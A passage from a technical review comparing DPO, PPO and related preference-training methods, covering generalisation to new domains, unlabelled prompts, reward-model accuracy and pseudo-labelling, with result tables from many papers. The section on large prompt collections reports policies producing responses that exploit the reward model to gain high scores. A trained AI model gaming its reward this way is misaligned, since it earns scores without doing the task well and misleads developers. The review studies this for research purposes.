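Rafailov and colleagues ran this test in the paper that introduced DPO. They trained the same supervised model, based on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, on comparisons of Reddit summaries, once with DPO and once with PPO. Both policies then summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles, and GPT-4 compared each summary with the reference summary in the dataset. The sampling temperature sets how randomly the policy chooses tokens, and at 0 the policy always chooses the most likely token.

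| Test prompts | Temperature | DPO win rate | PPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0 | 61% | 57% |
| news articles | 0 | 36% | 26% |
| news articles | 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

DPO's lead over PPO at temperature 0 grew from 4 points on Reddit posts to 10 on news articles. PPO had also trained on extra Reddit posts without comparisons, so this was a version of RMB-PO+. The extra posts came from the same source as the labelled ones, so they could fill gaps in the sample of Reddit posts but gave PPO no training on news. The result is evidence against a large benefit on news from extra Reddit prompts, but it does not show what extra news prompts would do.

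PPO differed from DPO in its prompts and also in training on fresh responses scored by a separate reward model. Its results also depend heavily on implementation. Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements against people's on Reddit summaries but not on news summaries. They called the result initial evidence that DPO policies can generalise about as well as PPO policies, which is a weaker claim than DPO's 10-point lead might suggest.

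*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) reports the opposite order on the same change of domain. GPT-4 preferred PPO's summaries to the reference in 8.5% of cases and DPO's in 6.0%. A supervised baseline scored 10.5%, and the paper's own method, DR-PO, scored 12.0%. All these win rates are far below those of Rafailov and colleagues, so differences in set-up must affect the results more than the choice between DPO and PPO does. The 2.5-point gap between PPO and DPO is also small. With 600 test articles, for example, its standard error would be about 1.5 points.

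A third paper, *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024), trains a policy to match an explicit reward model's scores as well as the preference labels. Judged by GPT-4o on 1,000 news articles, this policy won almost 80% of its comparisons with DPO on average. That would suggest that an explicit reward can help on new prompts even if the policy never trains on them. However, in all three papers, the paper's own method did best on news, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

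Sampling temperature can also favour one method. On Reddit summaries, *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) found that DPO improved as the temperature fell, while PPO got worse, probably because PPO's training had sampled at a temperature of 1. Rafailov and colleagues tested on news only at low temperatures, but this does not seem to explain PPO's poor result there, since their PPO policy did best at temperature 0 on Reddit posts.

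### Supervised training, best-of-16 and RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) examined whether RLHF generalises better than supervised training alone. It compared a supervised model, an RLHF policy trained with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks one of 16 responses from the supervised model. All three used LLaMA-7B. The study did not include DPO.

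For summarisation, the training data again came from Reddit, with about 64,000 comparisons for the reward model. Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both Reddit posts and news articles, followed by RLHF and then the supervised model. All three win rates were lower on news articles, by a similar amount, so RLHF's lead over the supervised model was about the same as on Reddit.

Comparing RLHF with best-of-16 helps to separate the policy's generalisation from the reward model's. Best-of-16 applies the reward model directly to summaries of each news article, whereas the RLHF policy relies on what it learned from Reddit posts. If the reward model were still accurate on news but the policy generalised poorly, best-of-16 should have lost less performance than RLHF. There is no sign of this, since their losses were similar. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%, and Kirk and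 colleagues attribute the drop in best-of-16 to the supervised model, which produced worse summaries to choose from.

For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used existing models from the AlpacaFarm project. On this task, RLHF beat best-of-16, and both beat the supervised model. On AlpacaEval, whose prompts come from several public datasets, all three fell by similar amounts relative to the reference responses. In direct comparisons with the supervised model, however, RLHF and best-of-16 each gained about 3.5 points when tested on AlpacaEval instead. RLHF had a clear advantage on a harder set of requests, each with several steps that often built on one another.

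The news articles are a change of domain, while the multi-step requests are closer to a kind of prompt that the training data mostly omit. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training method. The supervised AlpacaFarm model learned from answers written by another model, text-davinci-003. The RLHF policy started from that supervised model and also learned from human comparisons, so it had more data as well as a different objective.

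Later work makes it less likely that supervised training inherently generalises poorly. On decision-making tasks, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised training could match or beat reinforcement learning when the training prompts were varied and the examples included step-by-step reasoning. It attributes much of the earlier failure to training on prompts with fixed wording. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, supervised training generalises to new mixtures of problems if its data contain enough examples of every solution method those problems need. Both papers study supervised training and reinforcement learning without preference comparisons, so they qualify Kirk and colleagues' conclusions but don't help to rank DPO and PPO.

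### Held-out prompts from the same datasets

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for PPO, comparing the methods on dialogue and programming. The dialogue datasets include HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 170,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, and SafeRLHF, which has over 30,000 entries with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The programming datasets include CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The CodeContests score used here is the share of problems solved by submitting 10 programs chosen from 1,000 samples.

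| Test | Model | Supervised | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, score from a separate reward model | Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, relative helpfulness | Llama 2 7B | −2.12 | −2.86 | 1.69 |
| CodeContests, problems solved | Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 22.4% |

GPT-4 also compared the two policies' HH-RLHF responses directly. It preferred PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with ties in the rest.

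The HH-RLHF and programming tests used prompts or problems held out from the same datasets as the training data. At most, they can show the effect of sparse sampling, and 170,000 comparisons are not a sparse sample of HH-RLHF. They don't test performance on a region omitted from the preference data or in a new domain, although readers sometimes cite the paper as evidence that PPO generalises better.

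Xu and colleagues tested a mismatch between the recorded responses and those that the starting model writes, using the same prompts throughout. When that model had trained only on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, DPO produced safe responses to 55.4% of the SafeRLHF prompts. Further supervised training on SafeRLHF's safe responses raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs with two safe ones raised it to 95.8%. PPO scored 99.5% without the extra supervised training and 99.6% with it. DPO's sensitivity to these changes fits the earlier theory about missing responses.

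In the table, DPO's SafeRLHF figures match the run with extra supervised training and both filters, while PPO's match the run that started from the Alpaca model. DPO therefore had the advantage in preparation, so the difference in data doesn't explain PPO's lead.

On programming tasks, PPO had the advantage of a reward based on running each program the policy wrote against test cases, rather than on a learned reward model. DPO on CodeContests learned from a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs. On APPS, another set of programming problems, the researchers used iterative DPO, which trained on programs sampled from the model and labelled using test cases. With Code Llama 34B, this method solved 3.7% of competition-level problems, compared with 3.9% for supervised training and 9.1% for PPO, so access to test results was evidently not enough to match PPO. But none of these experiments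 used a reward model trained on preferences, so they could not test whether such a model fails on new prompts.

Tuning explains much of PPO's performance on code. A basic version solved 18.0% of introductory APPS problems, compared with 38.6% for the supervised model. Normalising the policy-gradient signal raised PPO's score to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a reference model that slowly followed the policy to 44.4%. Tuning added 26 points in total, more than tuned PPO's 10-point lead over iterative DPO. On HH-RLHF, however, the basic version already scored 0.706, well above DPO, so tuning cannot explain PPO's lead over DPO there. Poor tuning could still explain some of PPO's earlier failures on news.

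### The same transfer with newer models

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the move from Reddit to news with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, comparing DPO with PPO and GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. GPT-5-nano judged the resulting summaries against reference summaries. Each Llama policy below had supervised training on Reddit summaries and then learned from the same Reddit comparisons, either directly or through a reward model.

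| Training | Reddit win rate | News win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| supervised only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

The news win rates suggest that DPO has the largest difference of the three preference-trained policies because it did so well on Reddit. On news, all three are within two points of each other, and DPO improved on the supervised model by 22 points, compared with 30 on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues instead conclude from the last column that methods like DPO specialise too much in the source domain and are brittle outside it.

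A small difference between the two win rates can be a sign of failure. PPO trained on Reddit posts but did worse on them than the supervised model it started from. Karouzos and colleagues suspect unstable training and forgetting. The two win rates also come from comparisons with different reference summaries, one set for Reddit posts and the other for news articles. The base model's win rates differ by 29 points, which shows how much the task and the references can contribute before any preference training.

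The news win rate is the relevant figure for a developer who cares about the new domain, and it shows no clear winner between DPO and PPO. DPO was ahead in 2023, PPO was slightly ahead in 2024, and the two nearly tied with the newer models. These results come from different models, judges and implementations, so they do not form a trend, but they make it hard to argue that either method reliably generalises better to news.

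The starting model matters more. When Karouzos and colleagues ran DPO on the Llama base model without supervised training, its news win rate was 38.3%, about 20 points lower than with supervised training. OLMo gained much less from Reddit data than Llama did. PPO raised OLMo's news win rate from 39% to only about 42%, and GRPO raised it to about 43%.

DPO's learning rate was ten times that of PPO and GRPO, and its batch size was 128 compared with their 64. Careful tuning of each method could change differences of one or two points.

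### Cooking questions and violent requests

In two other tests by Karouzos and colleagues, the prompts are more like a region omitted from the preference data than a completely new domain. In one, the comparisons came from a Reddit forum for engineers and the test questions from a forum about cooking. Llama's win rate on cooking questions was 61.4% before any training, 60.1% after supervised training on engineering answers and 61.5% after DPO on engineering comparisons. Preference training made almost no difference, so the test has little power to distinguish between methods.

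The judge may have missed a difference in style. When a cook asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey flavour the bird, the DPO policy's answer focused on keeping the bird from sticking and stopping dripping fat from smoking or catching fire. Karouzos and colleagues describe this as an engineer's approach to cooking. The policy had carried over a habit that suited engineering questions to cooking questions, where nobody had expressed a preference for it. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum, DPO's win rate fell to 57.6% and the supervised model's to 57.1%.

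The other test used comparisons about cybercrime for training and requests about violence and physical harm for evaluation. The score is the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation system does not flag. For OLMo it was 48.2% before training, 46.6% after GRPO and 58.1% after DPO. KTO, which learns from responses labelled individually as desirable or undesirable, reached 76.5%. The DPO and KTO policies therefore seem to have carried some caution over from cybercrime to violent requests.

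This result does not show that learning without a reward model is safer on unseen requests. The DPO and KTO policies started from the base model, while the GRPO policy first had supervised training on cybercrime data. The moderation score also counts a useless or incoherent answer as safe if it contains nothing harmful. GRPO did raise the score on Llama, from 32.9% to 39.5%.

### When supervised training includes the new domain

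In further runs, Karouzos and colleagues included news articles and their reference summaries in supervised training but still used the Reddit comparisons for the preference stage. The starting policy had therefore been trained on news prompts, although the preference data contained none. The table shows Llama's win rates on news.

| Data for supervised training | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
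| Reddit only | 58.1% | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Reddit and news | 68.5% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| news only | 56.8% | 60.1% | 63.1% |

DPO did best after supervised training on the mixture and worst after training on news alone. On OLMo, DPO also did best after the mixture, with 66.9% compared with 55.9% for GRPO and 42.9% for PPO. The ranking depends so much on supervised training that it cannot be a general property of the preference methods.

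The drop after news-only training probably occurs because the starting policy has been trained to write news summaries, while the recorded comparisons contain Reddit summaries. Adding a round of supervised training on Reddit before DPO raised the news win rate from 56.8% to 65.6%. Xu and colleagues similarly found that DPO worked better on SafeRLHF when they first trained the starting model on responses from the preference dataset.

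Unlike unlabelled prompts, the news summaries show the policy what a summary of each article should look like, so the gain from mixed training does not measure the value of the articles alone.

### Separating the prompts from the method

None of these experiments isolates the effect of prompt coverage. A comparison between DPO and PPO changes the training objective, the responses and the optimiser, and PPO may also use different prompts. The extra prompts used by Rafailov and colleagues did not come from news, so their experiment cannot show whether news prompts help. Karouzos and colleagues had 287,000 unlabelled news articles, but when they fitted the reward model to Reddit comparisons, they also trained the PPO and GRPO policies on Reddit. Their runs on news used a reward model fitted to machine-labelled news comparisons, which changed the labels as well as the prompts.

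A cleaner test would fit one reward model to the Reddit comparisons and train two copies of the same policy against it. One copy would train on Reddit posts and the other on an equal number of news articles, with no news summaries or new labels for either. Both would use the same number of sampled responses and the same training settings. The difference between the two policies on held-out articles would measure the effect of training on news prompts.

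One reason to expect the policy with news prompts to do better is that the Reddit-trained reward model of Kirk and colleagues ranked 71.6% of news comparisons correctly, so its scores were informative on news. It may be less accurate on the policy's own summaries, though.

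## Adding unlabelled prompts to reward-model-based training

In a language-model pipeline, moving from RMB-PO to RMB-PO+ only requires adding unlabelled prompts. The result depends on which prompts are added and how accurately the reward model scores responses to them.

### Where the prompts come from and what they cost

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three sets of prompts. About 13,000 prompts had demonstrations written by annotators, and 33,000 had ranked responses for training the reward model. The PPO stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. These all came from customers using OpenAI's API, whereas annotators wrote some of the prompts in the other two sets. The developers removed near-duplicates and took at most 200 prompts per user.

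The labelled and unlabelled prompts therefore came from mostly the same source. The extra prompts could fill gaps where labelled prompts were sparse, but they were unlikely to introduce a new domain. InstructGPT shows how developers use unlabelled prompts in practice, but it doesn't show how much those prompts contributed.

Later collections are much larger. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a set of 1.25 million prompts built without human annotators. Most of the prompts come from public datasets such as UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and a smaller share comes from real users.

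Adding unlabelled prompts lengthens training, mainly because the policy has to generate responses to them. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that generating responses took over 95% of PPO's training time. The standard PPO run covered about 61,000 prompts in 60 hours on a large cluster, or roughly 1,000 prompts an hour. At that rate, another 20,000 prompts would add about 20 hours. Processing more prompts at once cut the run to 12 hours but lowered the average test score from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO took 9 hours on a dataset of about the same size.

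### Maths prompts with four reward models

Ivison and colleagues also varied the prompts while keeping the reward model fixed, which the tests on news articles did not do. Their policy was TÜLU 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on either 61,000 UltraFeedback comparisons or a mixture of 260,000 comparisons from six datasets. The mixture included UltraFeedback and about 7,000 comparisons of maths solutions.

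The target was GSM, a set of school-level maths word problems. The policy scored 46% on it before preference training. The table shows results for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO on the full set of UltraFeedback prompts.

| Reward model | Best-of-16 on GSM | PPO on GSM |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| 13B, mixture | 60.5% | 51.0% |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 67.0% | 58.0% |
| 70B, mixture | 67.5% | 51.5% |

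The researchers then ran PPO with each reward model on three smaller sets of prompts. The first was a random sample of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the second was the GSM training questions. The third contained maths prompts from UltraFeedback and two sets of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-1M. A 70B language model tagged the prompts by subject, and the researchers discarded the accompanying responses.

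Training on the GSM questions produced large gains with both 70B reward models, and the best policy reached 62%, 16 points above the starting policy. The prompts do not account for the whole gain, because PPO on the full UltraFeedback set reached 58% with one 70B reward model and 51.5% with the other. The best GSM run scored 4 points higher than the 58% run and used far fewer prompts.

With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, by contrast, the policy did worse on GSM after training on either set of maths prompts than after training on UltraFeedback prompts. The 13B mixture model and the 70B UltraFeedback model also did poorly with the collected maths prompts. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the weaker reward models generalise poorly to prompts unlike those in their training data.

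The best-of-16 results complicate this explanation. Using the 13B UltraFeedback reward model to choose among 16 of the starting policy's answers raised GSM accuracy from 46% to 60.5%, so the model often scored correct answers above incorrect ones. Its errors may have become serious only when PPO moved the policy towards answers that the starting policy rarely gave. If so, checking a reward model on the starting policy's responses would not be enough to show that its scores are safe to optimise on new prompts.

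### Effects on general ability

For a broader test, Ivison and colleagues combined UltraFeedback with 20,000 maths prompts and 20,000 coding prompts, then drew a random sample the size of the original set. About 40% of the sample came from the added prompts. The table compares policies trained on the original and mixed prompts. The average covers factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

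| Reward model | GSM: original → mixed | Coding: original → mixed | Average: original → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 → 54.5 | 47.7 → 47.8 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 51.0 → 50.5 | 46.8 → 43.8 | 61.6 → 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 → 56.5 | 47.3 → 48.4 | 62.8 → 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5 → 52.0 | 46.1 → 44.9 | 61.8 → 61.1 |

The average fell slightly with every reward model, and neither maths nor coding improved consistently. Ivison and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback is already diverse, so the new mixture mainly took training away from other tasks. But adding the new prompts to the full UltraFeedback set did not help either.

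The same mixed prompts hurt a policy based on Llama 3 8B much more. With a 70B reward model, the policy averaged 65.8 after training on UltraFeedback prompts and 58.9 after training on the mixed set. Its reasoning score was 60.8 in the first case and 40.6 in the second. PPO on the mixed prompts therefore left the policy worse than the supervised model it started from, which averaged 61.3. A drop this large in one run could reflect unstable training, and it does not show that maths and coding prompts usually have this effect.

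### More logic puzzles, better and worse reasoning

*Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals in RLHF* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a domain where a program can create as many prompts as needed. Its method, MuseD, starts from a conclusion and works backwards to premises that imply it. It uses invented nouns or Greek letters in place of familiar things, so a model can't answer from general knowledge. A program also scores the reasoning in each response, so the comparisons don't need human annotators.

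The researchers trained the reward model on about 270,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and 15,000 comparisons of puzzle solutions. They then used it to train Llama 3 8B Instruct with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts and different sets of puzzles. One run used the 6,587 puzzles from the reward model's training data. Another used 20,000 puzzles, most of which were not in that data. A third used 6,587 puzzles drawn from those 20,000.

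The table also includes a baseline without puzzles in either stage. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and the average covers five public logic tests, including the three shown.

| Puzzles in PPO | MuseD test | Average of other tests | ProntoQA | LogicalDeduction | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.3 | 41.1 | 72.8 | 32.7 | 41.2 |
| 6,587 from the reward model's data | 69.8 | 49.1 | 86.8 | 48.3 | 45.1 |
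| 6,587 drawn from the 20,000 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 81.8 | 39.3 | 48.0 |
| all 20,000 | 75.9 | 42.3 | 67.2 | 32.0 | 48.0 |

Expanding the set to 20,000 puzzles raised accuracy on new MuseD puzzles by 6 points, with no new comparisons. It also lowered the average on the other tests by nearly 7 points, almost back to the baseline without puzzles. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting from too large a share of puzzles. The larger run also involved more training, which may have contributed.

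The largest losses were on ProntoQA and LogicalDeduction, the two tests most similar to MuseD, while the score on FOLIO rose. Similarity of subject alone therefore does not predict where extra prompts will help. Answer format may partly explain these results. On another of the five tests, which has five choices per question, the original Llama model scored 0.4%, far below the 20% expected from guessing, because it did not follow the instructions properly. Training on many puzzles could have changed how the policy presented its answers as well as how it reasoned.

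Training on the same number of puzzles drawn from the larger set gave slightly worse results than training on the reward model's training puzzles. The difference on the MuseD test was 2 points, only about one and a half standard errors with 2,000 test puzzles. If the draw was random, roughly a third of the sample would also have come from the reward model's training puzzles. The result is weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that rewards are more accurate on familiar prompts.

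### How reward accuracy and closeness combine

A first-order calculation shows why the same reward model can make extra prompts helpful on one test and harmful on another. Let $V_s(\theta)$ be the policy's expected true reward at prompt $s$, and $\hat V_s(\theta)$ its expected learned reward. Ignoring the KL penalty, a small gradient step of size $\eta$ at an added prompt $s$ changes the true reward at a test prompt $\tilde s$ by approximately

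$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta V_{\tilde s}(\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta\hat V_s(\theta).$$

If the reward model is correct at $s$, up to an additive function of the state, then $\nabla\hat V_s=\nabla V_s$, and the product measures how much an improvement at the added prompt carries over to the test prompt. It is large and positive when similar changes to the policy help at both prompts, near zero when the prompts are unrelated, and negative when changes that help at one prompt hurt at the other.

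If the reward model reverses every reward difference at $s$, the sign of the product also reverses. A wrong reward then does the most harm on the test prompts closest to the added ones. Reward accuracy therefore matters more when the added prompts closely match the intended use. The break-even accuracy derived earlier applies to responses to these added prompts.

This account fits most of the results. The GSM training questions closely matched the GSM test, and the 70B reward models scored the answers well enough to help. With the 13B UltraFeedback model, the same match didn't help because optimising its scores led to worse answers. In the MuseD experiment, the reward was accurate enough to improve performance on new puzzles, but the changes it encouraged did not suit some other tests.

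### Larger collections of prompts

Adding prompts does not always help, even when the collection is very large. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added 5 million prompts to a set of 1 million. For a policy of about 25 billion parameters, the overall test score was 37.7 both with and without the new prompts.

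Their reward system compared most responses with a reference answer and gave a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 meant equal quality. About 90% of the new prompts received scores above 0.5. When the researchers inspected the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the references and had features that exploited the reward model. This exploitation was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

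They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. Adding these prompts to the original million raised a 150-billion-parameter policy's score on a harder test from 34.0 to 35.1. Training on maths and coding first, as well as adding the prompts, brought it to 35.4. In a human evaluation, the two changes together raised the overall score from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results than keeping 10%.

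A low score is only an indirect sign that a prompt is useful, because it may mean either that the policy has room to improve or that the reward model undervalues a good response. Selecting low-scoring prompts worked on this collection because reward-model exploitation was common among the high scores. A different reward model could need a different rule.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that the test performance of policies based on GLM4-9B improved early in policy training, but more data then brought only marginal gains even though the learned reward kept rising. This resembles the plateau in the neural bandit, where using more than twice as many unlabelled states as comparisons added little. Sampling four responses per prompt instead of one improved most test results but required about four times as much sampling.

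Choosing prompts also takes computation, since most selection methods must first sample responses to every candidate. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) selects prompts using only the beginnings of responses. Policies trained on the selected prompts performed about as well as those trained on the full collection, and selection took 3.7 to 9.1 times less computation than with complete responses. The method estimates how much a policy can learn from a prompt, not whether a reward model scores responses to it correctly.

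### Leaving out prompts that the reward model scores badly

Some developers use only prompts that the reward model is likely to handle well. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that prompts from outside the reward model's distribution often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Its developers therefore reused prompts from the reward model's own preference data, which makes the method RMB-PO. They also left out maths and competitive programming, because later stages could check those answers by rules or by running code. In early experiments, including maths prompts had lowered the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, by 2%, which is less than one problem.

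*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a similar division, with a reward model for general text prompts, including multilingual ones, and rule-based checks for maths answers. Using the reward model only where no better check exists avoids some errors, but the remaining prompts may still include languages or tasks that it scores inaccurately.

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested several sources of prompts with a 106-billion-parameter policy and an existing reward model. They kept only the prompts and discarded the human preference labels. With prompts from HelpSteer3, the learned reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. HH-RLHF prompts also damaged coding and instruction following until the researchers removed examples with missing or faulty responses.

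The final run used 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts. The win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult requests, and from 38.6% to 53.0% on its creative writing section. The other scores the researchers monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points.

On HelpSteer3, clear separation between recorded responses did not ensure reliable reward-model scores for the policy's own responses, which RMB-PO+ needs. The dataset had looked promising before training because the reward model scored its preferred responses 6.7 points higher on average than its rejected ones. This was the largest difference among the three datasets examined, compared with 4.2 points for HH-RLHF.

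### Measuring uncertainty on new prompts

A more general approach estimates the reward model's uncertainty on each new response. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains $K$ reward models on different data splits or with different random seeds and measures their disagreement:

$$U(s,a)=\mathrm{std}\big(\hat r_1(s,a),\dots,\hat r_K(s,a)\big).$$

A large value suggests that the response, the prompt or both are unlike the training data. A small value may only mean that all the models make the same mistake, as Dai and colleagues warn about ensembles.

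The measure can also include disagreement that makes no difference to training. Suppose one reward model gives two responses scores of 1 and 2, and another gives them 5 and 6. The standard deviation is 2 for each response, yet both models score the second response 1 point higher than the first. It therefore makes more sense to measure disagreement about score differences between responses to the same prompt, and that disagreement is zero in this example.

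*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger but slower language model to compare pairs of responses when the reward model is uncertain about them. On reward-model benchmarks, this was significantly more accurate than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. It also improved the policies trained with the combined system. The approach keeps difficult prompts in training, provided that the stronger model is more reliable on them.

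Another option is to subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward. The *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) estimates a distribution of rewards for each response, and the estimated uncertainty responds to both corrupted labels and a change of domain. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter policy on HH-RLHF prompts, the paper's penalty worked better than subtracting the predicted standard deviation or drawing a random reward from the distribution.

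Uncertainty penalties work less well when a whole prompt is unfamiliar. If the uncertainty is the same for every response to a prompt, subtracting it lowers all their scores equally and leaves the policy gradient unchanged. A developer would have to remove the prompt, reduce the reward differences between its responses, or use a larger KL coefficient.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) supports removing prompts from categories where the reward model performs badly. It adds a second output to the reward model that predicts whether an input belongs to such a category, and reports that these predictions are accurate. The method requires knowing some of the weak categories in advance, and removing their prompts leaves the policy without direct training on them.

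### Labelling some of the prompts instead

A developer with new prompts could instead pay annotators to compare responses to some of them. These comparisons can correct the reward model's errors on such prompts, which sampling more responses cannot do. The developer can then train the policy on the same prompts, so the decision is partly how to split the budget between labels and sampling.

None of these experiments compares labelled and unlabelled prompts at a fixed budget, but MuseD allows a rough comparison. Adding 15,000 puzzle comparisons to the reward model's data, and their prompts to PPO, raised accuracy on the MuseD test by 12.5 points and the average on the other tests by 8. Adding about 13,400 more puzzles to PPO without comparisons raised the MuseD score by a further 6 points but nearly erased the gain on the other tests. The labelled step changed both the reward model and the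 prompts, so its gains cannot be attributed to the labels alone.

Hou and colleagues recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model and a moderate number of good prompts for the policy. They also found that adding different prompts to the reward model's data helped more than adding different responses to the same prompts, which favours spreading comparisons over many prompts. InstructGPT's annotators ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons each but covers fewer prompts for the same effort.

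Ivison and colleagues likewise rank preference data quality as the most important factor and extra prompts as the least. Under DPO, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets, a much wider range than when they changed the prompts for PPO. However, this comparison was between different datasets and did not test adding labels for a chosen set of prompts.

More labels do not always improve the policy. Expanding the data for their 13B reward model from 61,000 to 260,000 comparisons raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the PPO policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6. Most of the additional comparisons came from general chat and online forums, so we can infer little from this result about the value of labels on prompts close to the intended use.

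A small labelled sample of the new prompts could also help a developer decide whether to add the rest. Annotators could compare 400 pairs of the policy's responses to the sampled prompts. If the reward model agreed with 70% of their choices, the 95% margin of error would be about 4.5 points, which would put its agreement rate well above the 50% expected from guessing.

The reward model's accuracy should be judged against how often humans agree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If their choices are independent, even a reward model that always picks the majority preference would match a single annotator only 73% to 84% of the time. An accuracy of 70% would be fairly good, while 55% would be a reason to collect more comparisons before adding the prompts. Measuring accuracy again during training would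 reveal errors that appear only as the policy's responses change.

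## Pseudo-labels and unlabelled trajectories

DPO's loss has no term for a state without a comparison, but a developer can create the missing comparison by using a model to pick the preferred response. The model's pick is called a *pseudo-label*, and it allows DPO-style training on unlabelled prompts without reinforcement learning. In the Gemma-2B experiment described earlier, a separate reward model supplied the labels for extra rounds of DPO. Three other methods start from a small set of human comparisons and differ in the unlabelled data they need.

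*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (SSRM; He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) labels existing pairs of responses. *Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA; Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts from prompts alone. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (SSPO; Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts with one response each.

| Method | Unlabelled input | What decides the pseudo-label |
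|---|---|---|
| SSRM | a prompt and two responses | a preference model's own confident prediction |
| SPA | a prompt | the policy's implicit reward on two responses it generates |
| SSPO | a prompt and one response | whether the response scores above a learned threshold |

### Self-training on unlabelled pairs

SSRM trains a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts which response people would prefer. He and colleagues first fitted the model to the human comparisons, then used it to label the unlabelled pairs and kept those where its confidence was at least 80%. They retrained it on the human-labelled pairs and the kept pairs together, and repeated the cycle three times.

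The data consisted of about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets, with most of the labels hidden. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent.

| Model | Human labels used | Human labels only | After three rounds | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |

Self-training closed 76% of the gap to full labelling for Gemma and 88% for Llama. A Gemma-2B policy trained with DPO scored 2.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench when it used SSRM's labels and 1.76 when it used labels from the model trained only on human comparisons. The labelled and unlabelled pairs came from the same mixture of datasets, so these results concern sparse labelling within one distribution.

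### Generating and judging pairs for new prompts

Kim and colleagues first trained a Mistral-7B model with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, 3.3% of the dataset. They then ran rounds on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 further prompts from the same dataset. In each round, the policy generated two responses per prompt, and the one with the higher implicit reward became the preferred response. They computed this reward relative to the model before any preference training, but then ran DPO on the pairs with the latest policy as the reference.

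The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7.6% to 15.4%, and the MT-Bench score rose from 6.38 to 6.94. Both gains are relative to the model before preference training, so they include any improvement from the 2,000 human comparisons.

SPA trains less hard on doubtful labels. For the least confident pairs, the loss gives a small weight $\alpha$ to the opposite order, so it is lowest at a confidence of $1-\alpha$ instead of 100%. To find these pairs, SPA uses an imaginary policy whose logits (the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities) are

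$$(1+\lambda)h_\theta-\lambda h_{\mathrm{ref}},$$

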